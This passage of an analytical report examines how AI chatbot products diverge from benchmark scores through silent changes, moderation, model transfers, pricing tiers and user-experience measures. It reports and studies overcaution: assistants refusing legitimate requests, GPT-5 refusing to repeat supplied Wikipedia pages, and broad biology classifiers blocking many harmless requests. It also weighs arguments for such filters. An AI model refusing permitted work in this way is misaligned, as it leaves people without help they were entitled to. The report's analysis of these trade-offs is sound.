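| Claude's earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted, because of a bug | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to keep messages short | 16 – 20 April | Worse code |

None of these affected the API, so a standard benchmark run would not have detected them. This case shows that most clearly, although Claude Code is a tool for programmers and not a general chat assistant.

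Before lowering the default effort setting, Anthropic measured a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed for most tasks. It judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed about whether the extra speed was worth it. They could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff. The company had meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude would then continue a task without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. A benchmark that runs without a break would never trigger the bug, which appeared only after the kind of pause a programmer might take for lunch. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside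 the company. Anthropic promised that more employees would use exactly the same version as the public.

The instruction about length limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic said it would now run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. If users notice losses that small, a company could need many tests to find them first.

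Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and rejected suggestions that it hadn't been open with users. The published account is detailed, but it came out about seven weeks after the first change. Until then, many users had no good way to tell whether the product had become worse or they had just had a bad week. Anthropic acknowledged that it also had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback.

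### Asking the same questions every day

Outsiders can track such changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says five models were tested. If so, those 22 questions alone would produce 7,700 answers over the 70 days.

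Full Fact used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot gives good sources and admits uncertainty
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

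The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave old policies or figures as current. Several also described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK, which could mislead someone in Scotland or Wales about their rights. There were only a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

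A test on a single day can miss an unreliable answer. If a chatbot gets a question about voter ID right on six days out of seven, a one-day test has an 86% chance of finding no error. Over ten weeks, the chatbot would be wrong on about ten days, and anyone who asked on one of those days would have no hint that the answer might be different the next day.

Consistency isn't always good, however. A chatbot that repeats an outdated benefit rate every day is more consistent than one that corrects its answer when the rate changes. Full Fact measures accuracy and timeliness separately, which helps to tell these cases apart.

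Explaining a change is harder than detecting it. If an assistant answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the cause could be a new model, different search results, a server fault or chance. Asking each question several times a day would show how much the answers normally vary. A change well beyond that would suggest that something had happened to the model, the product or the service.

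Twenty-two questions a day are also too few to catch a rare fault. When Anthropic's first fault affected 0.8% of requests, a daily test of that size would have encountered the fault about once every six days. At the 16% peak, three or four of the 22 answers would have come from the wrong servers, but the peak lasted only an hour.

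## Refusals, filters and content policy

Companies also decide which requests their assistants will refuse, and they can change those decisions without telling users. Censorship made up 15.3% of the frustrations in the survey by Awan and colleagues. These included refusals of legitimate requests and blocks on creative writing, and a disproportionate share involved ChatGPT and Claude.

Grok's users put content policy first among their reasons for choosing the platform, rating its importance 3.69 out of 5. Awan and colleagues conclude that Grok draws people who find other platforms too restrictive. That's likely, but the survey asked only how important content policy was, not whether people wanted it looser. With 26 ratings, the true average could be half a point higher or lower.

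### Where a request can be stopped

| Layer | How it works | What a user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model to decline some requests | A refusal in the model's own words |
| System prompt | The company lists topics to avoid or handle carefully | A refusal, a warning or a vaguer answer |
| Separate filter | A classifier (a smaller AI system) checks the request or the answer | An error message, or an answer that stops partway |
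| Transfer | The product passes a flagged request to a less capable model | A normal answer from a different model |

Training affects everyone who uses the model, but a company can change its system prompt, filters and transfer rules overnight and apply different ones in the app and the API.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial filters, including one from OpenAI, found that they both flagged acceptable text and missed hate speech.

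### Is the chat window stricter than the API?

For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive prompts about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as drugs and violence. The prompts ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a head of state. During one week in October 2025, a researcher sent each prompt to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the API and once through the chat interface.

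Three judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated, for example because it refused or withheld information. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the researchers, who acted together as one human judge. The team also tried to use Gemini, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge found one answer more moderated.

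| Judge | Gemini, chat stricter | Gemini, API stricter | ChatGPT, chat stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The paper concludes that chat interfaces consistently moderate more than APIs. All three judges lean that way, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge. The humans saw a difference in 14 of 200 pairs, splitting nine to five, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. Claude's verdicts on ChatGPT matched the humans' in 14% of pairs. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the chat interface as through the API, leaving more room for disclaimers, which an AI judge might count as moderation.

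The team also used a classifier that labeled each answer separately. It marked 82% of chat answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. ChatGPT accounted for the whole gap, with 86% in chat and 26% through the API. Gemini was stricter through the API, with 89% compared with 78% in chat.

The study had no harmless questions for comparison, so it can't show whether the chat interfaces are stricter about sensitive topics or more cautious about everything. It also collected only one answer per question from each route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence that the chat interfaces moderated sensitive prompts more strongly, which is more than the human judgments can support.

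Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found much larger differences, though for a single claim. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an argument that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests which migration erodes. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this argument. Every model gave sensible ratings to two control statements, one well established and one long refuted.

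| Date | Model | Chat interface | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In October, Grok's chat ratings ranged from 10 to 92. They settled at around 71 after a reported system prompt change that xAI never documented.

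In February, 13 of the 15 answers from Grok's default chat mode were a bare zero, and the other two were 40 and 42. In one response, the model wrote 40 and then added a zero. Grok seemed to have turned against the claim, but Scarso and colleagues think this was a malfunction rather than a considered judgment, so it may not have been a change of policy. Either way, anyone relying on the API's steady 75 would have been badly wrong about what Grok's users were seeing.

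Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 chat runs but rated it 25 every time through the API. Its successor Opus 4.6 rated it 15 in the chat interface. Scarso and colleagues regret this change because they consider refusal the most defensible response. However, a user can at least learn from a low rating that the claim has little scientific support.

### Counting refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and counts how often they refuse. In summer 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

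Most of that drop is in refusals that gave the length of the text as a reason, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. But length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused a page about the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, although it repeated longer pages in more than 380 other cases.

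The system also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In the following week, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but call any link speculation.

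These percentages are based on very few pages, and the 20% for abortion was only two. When the researchers ran some prompts 100 times each, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements that it had never refused in the regular monitoring. At that rate, a single request has a one in four chance of getting through. The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they had no similar batch of repeated runs from before the rise, so chance may account for part of the increase.

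Over-refusal benchmarks use natural requests that are harmless but resemble forbidden ones. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts, including one that asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Its 200 unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

Suppose one model refuses 2% of the safe prompts and 70% of the unsafe ones, while another refuses 10% and 98%. The first would annoy fewer people, but it would help with many more of the unsafe prompts. The benchmark can measure both rates, but someone has to decide how to weigh them.

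A fixed list of prompts also can't show how often a particular person will be refused, since a crime novelist will probably see many more refusals than an accountant. Counting only outright refusals misses partial answers. Dai and colleagues found that newer models sometimes replaced or removed parts of a text while seeming to comply, and their system didn't count these responses as refusals.

### When another model answers

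Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when it launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but adds safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

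One of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. Anthropic said in a statement from its developer account, reproduced in frb's post *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that invisible safeguards could be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after users objected.

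Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a transfer, but the transfers were probably concentrated among people who often ask about subjects such as biology.

The transfers also made benchmark scores hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| What counts when a classifier flags a question | Score | Rank |
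|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's answer | 93.18% | 2nd |
| A wrong answer | 55.56% | 94th |

The difference is 37.6 points, so about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8. The two methods gave almost the same result on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%), so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps transfer flagged requests by default, so a chat user's results would be closer to the higher GPQA score. Programmers using the API get a refusal unless they set up transfers themselves, so their results would be closer to the lower one. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 itself would have answered all the questions.

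Even the higher score leaves out two things that can happen in the app. After a transfer, the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back, so one flagged message can affect later answers on other topics. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a transfer.

Fable 5's safeguards changed more than once during the summer. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June because of US export controls. When it returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In early August, an update reduced transfers of biology-related requests to another model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms or lab results should now reach Fable 5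 much more often, but those about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to another model. The GPQA scores from June may therefore no longer apply.

On 12 July, Arena restricted Fable 5's scores to votes cast since 1 July in its rankings for code, images, documents and web search. Arena gave no reason, but the cutoff matches the date of the model's return, so it probably wanted to exclude votes on the version with the old safeguards. However, Arena didn't mention the main text ranking in its notice, and it isn't clear why it would have left that ranking unchanged if the safeguards were the reason.

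### The case for broad filters

Anthropic mainly argues that the same knowledge can help both a medical researcher and an attacker. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests at launch, including many it knew were probably harmless, and said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

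Some blocking of harmless requests is hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous. A narrow filter catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A broad filter catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%.

| Filter | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | about 10,000 |
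| Broad | 99 | about 100,000 |

The broad filter stops nine additional dangerous requests and about 90,000 additional harmless ones. That would be absurd if the danger were spam, but it could be reasonable if one of the nine might help someone start an epidemic. Transfers also make mistakes less harmful, because the person still gets an answer.

Satisfaction surveys can't be used to judge whether a filter's protection justifies blocking some harmless requests, because users notice the blocked requests, but the people the filter protects may never have used the product.

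But this argument covers only a few dangerous subjects. It doesn't justify blocking a dark short story or refusing to repeat Wikipedia's page on the Weinstein effect, as GPT-5 did because the page's allegations might be defamatory. Even in biology, the August update suggests that many of the original blocks were unnecessary, although Anthropic needed time to find out which ones. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that some users had already complained that the company's earlier filters blocked too much.

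### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Awan and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure caused by too little constraint on the model, and censorship as one caused by too much. They argue that tightening filters to reduce hallucination may increase perceived censorship, and that loosening them to reduce perceived censorship may increase hallucination.

Their survey can't test this because it measured neither how often the platforms invented facts nor how often they refused. If there were a strict trade-off, we would expect a platform with many complaints about one to have few about the other. ChatGPT had many of both, but it also had the most users, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

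The argument also leaves out the difference between "I don't know", which is the right response when a model lacks the facts, and "I won't", which is right when answering could do harm. A filter that blocks requests for malware doesn't stop a model from inventing court cases. Training a model to indicate when it can't find a case doesn't have to make it more likely to refuse to write a murder scene.

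The main drawback of reducing hallucination is that the model gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a model has high confidence in its answers to 70 out of 100 questions, all of them correct, and would get 10 of the other 30 right by guessing. If it guesses, it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it responds "I don't know" to those 30, it gives 70 right answers and no wrong ones. Some users might find the model less helpful when it doesn't guess, but few would call it censored.

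The two can overlap, however. GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on "tech bros" because it contained recent claims about real people that the model couldn't verify. The user had supplied the text and hadn't asked whether it was true, so caution about false information led to a needless refusal. Dai and colleagues also found such refusals inconsistent, since GPT-5 repeated many similar pages.

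Stricter filters can increase factual errors if they send questions to a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, though those tasks may also have been harder. If Fable 5 is better at biology than the models that replace it, the August update should have reduced both unnecessary blocks and wrong answers.

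## Price, usage limits and speed

A chat user who chooses a cheap plan or uses up an allowance may not get a highly ranked model, even without triggering a filter.

### The ranked version and the subscriber's version

Arena often puts a model's reasoning effort in its name, as in gpt-6-astra-max. Arena's changelog lists 17 models that joined the main text ranking between 1 September and 26 October 2026. Eight of them ran at "max" or "xhigh" (extra high), four ran at "high", and five had no setting in their names. All nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran at "high" or above.

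The table shows what the three companies' chat apps offered in late November and early December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's plan comparison and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

| Plan | Models for ordinary chat | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | None on everyday text chats, but separate ones for files, images and voice |
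| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2, up to High effort | A limit on Thinking |
| ChatGPT Pro ($100 or $200) | The same up to Extra High, plus GPT-6 Pro | A weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro |
| Claude Free | Sonnet, Haiku | "Limited" |
| Claude Pro | Also Opus, and Fable for an extra charge | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Claude Max | Also Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Pro |
| Claude Ultra | Same as Max | 10 times Pro per week, no five-hour limit |
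| Gemini Free | Chosen automatically | Standard |
| Google AI Plus ($4.99) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times Free |
| Google AI Pro ($19.99) | Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen | 4 times Free |
| Google AI Ultra (from $99.99) | Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon, Hydrogen | 5 or 20 times AI Pro |

Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in November, but in the Gemini app it comes only with the Ultra plan. Arena ranked GPT-6 Astra at max effort. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Astra is available only through GPT-6 Pro, which requires at least the $100 plan. Plus subscribers can use Astra only in Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and programming.

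Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found that nearly all US consumers who paid for a major AI service in April 2026 had a plan costing $30 a month or less. Unless spending has changed a lot since then, very few of them can use the top-ranked model in its maker's own app, because that requires a more expensive plan.

Anthropic's best models are a little easier to access. *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that Pro subscribers can use Fable 5.2 if they buy usage credits, and that some paid plans got extra Fable use for a limited time after its launch. Free users can't use it. The "Max" in Arena's ranking is an effort setting and does not refer to Anthropic's Max plan.

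The same model can also run at a lower reasoning setting in the app than in the ranking. Arena ranked GPT-6 Sol at max, but ChatGPT offers it only up to Extra High, and Plus subscribers get only up to High. Arena ranked GPT-5.6 Luna at xhigh, but free users get only the default setting and a Think button for harder questions. The app and API labels may not match exactly, so it's hard to say how large these differences are.

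They may not matter much for easy questions, since the amount of reasoning rarely affected accuracy in the tests by Wang, Baumann and colleagues. They matter more for a long proof or a tricky bug, which are the kinds of requests for which people are most likely to consult a ranking.

Arena ranks some versions closer to everyday use. It added GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and Claude Opus 5 at both high and max effort in July. But covering every setting would require more votes to keep the ranking as precise. If each model had four entries and the total number of votes stayed the same, each entry would get a quarter of the votes and its margin of error would roughly double. The leaders' scores are already so close that this could make the ranking even less useful for choosing a model.

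### Running out

Companies used to set many of their limits as a number of messages. Before May 2026, Google allowed up to 30 prompts a day to Gemini 3.1 Pro on its Plus plan, 100 on Pro and 500 on Ultra. On 17 May, Google switched to limits based on computing use. A message now uses more or less of the allowance depending on its complexity, the features involved and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

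The new system is fairer to people who ask short questions, but they can't as easily tell how many questions they have left. Claude's effort setting has a similar effect. Anthropic warns that higher effort takes longer and uses up limits faster, and recommends low or medium for routine tasks. A user who chooses the top-ranked setting may therefore get better answers but reach the limit partway through the day.

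When a user reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT sometimes continues the conversation with another model. On the $200 plan, it automatically moves users who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller "mini" model. As with the router failure at GPT-5's launch, the product gets worse while every model in it keeps its benchmark score, but these limits affect the heaviest users.

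The amount of text a model could take into account also depended on the plan. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the limit was 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus and 128,000 for Pro. Sixteen thousand tokens is roughly 12,000 English words, so a free user with a long report or a very long chat could run into a limit that a test through the API wouldn't reveal.

Frustrations in the survey by Awan and colleagues included usage limits and slow responses. The researchers give a cap on free messages as an example of a limit, and delays on paid plans as an example of slowness. If these examples are typical, people who pay may face fewer limits but longer waits, since the stronger models and higher settings they pay for are also slower.

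Some of those complaints are now out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats in August 2026. That must have changed the experience of many free users a good deal, but the change would not have shown up in any test of the model.

### A 25% price rise

Awan and colleagues asked paying subscribers what they would do if the price went up by 25%.

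| Response | ChatGPT (69 people) | Claude (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% | 5.6% |

The platforms did not differ significantly. Because the survey included only 69 ChatGPT subscribers, the share who would keep their plan could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 55%. The 5.6% of Claude subscribers who would give up AI is one person.

 

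If these answers were accurate, a price rise would reduce a company's revenue. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $20 a month, or $2,000. At $25, the 43.5% who kept their plan would bring in about $1,090, plus whatever the others paid for cheaper plans. The company would need 80 of the 100 to stay to keep its revenue at $2,000.

People probably overstate how strongly they would react to a price rise. It's hard to believe that one in seven paying ChatGPT users would give up AI altogether over a few dollars a month when free versions exist, especially in a sample made up mostly of daily users. Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers, and saying "I'd leave" is a natural way to object to a higher price.

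Egan and colleagues have better evidence, from 114 billion card transactions by 174 million US consumers. Their model of the market also indicates that buyers are highly sensitive to price. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of paying customers were still paying a year later, so some of the people who told Awan and colleagues they would leave might have left anyway.

### Are paying users happier?

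The Awan survey found no significant difference in satisfaction between free and paying users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For ChatGPT, free users averaged 3.72 and paying users 3.87, with 69 people in each group. The researchers conclude that satisfaction depends mainly on the basic model and little on premium features.

ACSI found higher scores among premium users on all six platforms it covered.

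| Platform | Premium | "Basic" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 82 | 76 |
| ChatGPT | 80 | 73 |
| Copilot | 79 | 74 |
| Grok | 79 | 71 |
| Claude | 76 | 73 |
| Perplexity | 74 | 71 |

The two results are compatible. ChatGPT's seven-point gap on ACSI's scale equals about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The Awan survey measured a gap of 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.22 to +0.52, which includes 0.28. The survey would have needed about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28, so its result is weak evidence that paying makes no difference.

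ACSI may understate the gap between paying and free users, because its "basic" scores are identical to its scores for all users. If the 73 for ChatGPT covers everyone and a fifth of them pay, the free users' average would be about 71.

But a higher score among subscribers doesn't show that the subscription made them happier. People who like an assistant are more likely to pay for it, and those who are disappointed cancel. With so many customers leaving within a year, the ones who remain should be fairly satisfied even if the paid version is no better. To test whether the subscription itself raises satisfaction, a company could give a paid plan to randomly chosen free users and compare their ratings with those of the other free users.

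Paying customers also use very different products. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists more images, file uploads and memory among the benefits of its cheapest paid plan, but Go subscribers get the same text model as free users. A Go subscriber and a $200 Pro subscriber would both count as paying customers, but there's little reason to expect paying to have the same effect on their satisfaction.

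### The cost of one success

A benchmark score is more useful to a buyer alongside the price of getting a task done. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, and the user keeps trying until one works. The first attempt always costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back at the start, so the expected cost E satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E

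which gives E = c/p.

In an invented example, a stronger model costs 24 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a weaker one costs one cent and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs 30 cents with the stronger model and two cents with the weaker one, so the weaker model is the better choice if only money matters.

The cost of an attempt also includes the user's time. If waiting for an answer and checking it takes t hours, and an hour is worth w, each attempt costs c + wt rather than c. The table values time at $20 an hour.

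| Cost of one success | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | $0.30 | $0.02 |
| 3 minutes per attempt with either model | $1.55 | $2.02 |
| 5 minutes with the stronger, 3 with the weaker | $2.38 | $2.02 |

When both models take the same time, the stronger model becomes the better choice above about 67 seconds per attempt because it needs fewer attempts. If it is also two minutes slower, the weaker model is again the better choice. For someone who can do other work while waiting, only the checking time counts, which favors the stronger model.

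The formula holds only if failures are random. A model that always solves half of all tasks and never solves the rest also has a 50% success rate, but repeating a task it can't do only wastes money. The formula also requires the user to notice failures. If someone accepts the first answer unchecked and a mistake costs $10, the expected cost is $2.24 with the stronger model and $5.01 with the weaker one.

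A subscriber pays nothing extra for a message until the allowance runs out, but each attempt uses up part of that allowance. Suppose it covers either 100 quick answers or ten at high effort, with the same success rates as before. The quick setting would produce about 50 successes, compared with eight at high effort. High effort makes sense for tasks that quick answers can't solve, but would be wasteful as a default.

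Arena's cost per task is a step toward this kind of comparison, and more informative than the price per token that companies advertise. A model priced at $1 per million tokens costs six cents per task if it uses 60,000 tokens, while one priced at $3 costs three cents if it uses 10,000. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its training material. It advises people who are close to their limits to lower the effort on a new model before switching to an older or smaller one, because a leading model at low or medium effort, it says, often beats an older one at high effort. That may well be true, but Anthropic has an interest in keeping customers on its newest models, and users can check the advice on a few of their own tasks.

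### Do better models win customers?

Benchmark scores seem to matter to some buyers. Egan and colleagues found that customers switch providers more often around major releases, which suggests that at least some paying customers follow improvements in capability.

However, a release brings publicity as well as a better model, and sometimes a special offer, such as the extra usage Anthropic gave subscribers when it launched Fable 5.2. Comparing releases that raised benchmark scores a lot with equally publicized ones that barely raised them would show more clearly what customers respond to.

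Egan and colleagues also found that buyers' preferences for particular providers are weak compared with their general taste for AI, and that buyers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. The researchers think a company could still charge more if its model were much better than its rivals', but the leading models have so far converged. This fits the idea that users care about capability even when it can't explain how they choose between close competitors.

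Payments are an imperfect measure of what people think of a model. Only about 2.9% of US consumers paid for one of the four major services in the study in April 2026, and the data leave out free users and business contracts. Subscriptions can also include unrelated products. Google AI Pro comes with five terabytes of storage and, in some countries, a version of YouTube with fewer ads, so a family that needs photo storage may be paying for Gemini 4 Neon without having compared it with other models.

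## UXBench and other attempts to measure experience

Card payments show which assistants people buy, but not which answers disappoint them. The companies that run the assistants know more about that, because their logs record what users do after each answer. A few users click a dislike button, but many more ask again. Asking again is implicit feedback, meaning behavior that signals satisfaction or annoyance without a rating.

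*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of user experience built using both kinds of feedback. It has 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a mainstream Chinese chat assistant. The paper doesn't name the assistant, but most of the researchers work at Tencent, on the team behind its assistant Yuanbao.

| Task | Cases | What the model gets | What it has to do |
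|---|---|---|---|
| UX Judge | 2,000 | A conversation and the assistant's answer | Predict whether the user was satisfied |
| UX Eval | 4,900 | A request whose original answer disappointed the user | Write a better answer |
| UX Recovery | 500 | A conversation that ends in a complaint | Write a reply that wins the user back |

UX Judge takes its correct answers from users' own reactions, and half of its cases are good and half are bad. The other two tasks score new replies that the user never saw, so they need a judge to stand in for the user. Hong and colleagues trained one from Tencent's model Hunyuan 3, using about 17,000 cases in which users had given explicit feedback. The score is the percentage of replies that the judge predicts will satisfy the user. UX Eval uses only requests that went wrong the first time, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of all users are dissatisfied.

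### Signs of an unhappy user

Hong and colleagues looked for six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions.

| Sign | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing it | 4,773 |
| Skimming the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Explicit dislikes appeared in 0.16% of sessions. At that rate, 70,000 sessions would contain only about 114 dislikes, but UX Judge and UX Eval together have 5,900 bad cases. The team must have relied mainly on other signs or selected logs with feedback, so the benchmark can't show how often users are dissatisfied.

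Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of the signs, and the software finds them by comparing the wording of consecutive messages. It could therefore flag someone who asks for 15% of 80 and then for 15% of 90, even if they were happy with the first answer. A language model checks the matches, which should remove some of these mistakes.

The rule for skimming uses the time t, in seconds, before the user's next message and the number of characters n in the answer. An answer counts as skimmed if

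t / n < 0.15 and t < 30

The first condition is the same as t < 0.15n, so it allows more time for longer answers. At 200 characters, it allows 0.15 × 200 = 30 seconds, which is also the limit in the second condition. Above that length, only the 30-second limit matters.

| Characters in the answer | Limit from the first condition | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
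| 100 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 200 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 400 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |

The answers in UX Judge average 748 characters in good cases and 836 in bad ones, so the length adjustment has no effect on a typical answer. A fast reader who replies 29 seconds after a 250-character answer counts as skimming, while someone who gives up on a 2,000-character answer after 31 seconds does not.

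Skimming isn't always a bad sign either, since a user who finds the phone number they wanted in the first line has no reason to read on. Hong and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at skimmed answers that came before a dislike. This shows that the rule can catch unhappy users, but not how many satisfied users it also catches. Agent Arena had to redefine two of its behavioral signals because of similar problems.

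### Judging an answer and writing one

The table shows results for six of the 26 general models, in percent.

| Model | UX Judge | UX Eval | UX Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3 | 44.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 30.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 41.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 57.1 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.5 | 49.7 | 11.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 predicted users' reactions better than the other general models, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Every model predicted good reactions too often. Opus 4.7 recognized 89.1% of the good cases but only 61.5% of the bad ones, while DeepSeek V3 recognized 99.7% of the good cases and 11.6% of the bad ones. The task is hard for people too. Three experts with call-center experience got 66%, 68% and 74% right on 50 cases each.

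Judging feedback and writing satisfying answers are different skills. GPT-5.2 came second at the first but 25th of 26 at the second. When Hong and colleagues compared good and bad answers to the same request, the good ones tended to open naturally, address what the user had left unsaid and give practical help without too much caution. Among the bad cases in UX Judge, the most common fault was wordiness (34%), ahead of incomplete work (25%) and factual errors (11%).

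Refusals and safety problems made up under 1% of the bad cases, although censorship was the second most common frustration in the Awan survey. One likely reason is that Hong and colleagues removed conversations with sexual, violent or other harmful content before building the benchmark, and assistants are most likely to refuse in those conversations.

GPT-5.2's low rank in writing depends heavily on the judge. The researchers also scored the UX Eval answers with general models and got very different percentages.

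| Judge | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 30.8 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5 | 97.3 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5 | 95.9 | 82.3 |

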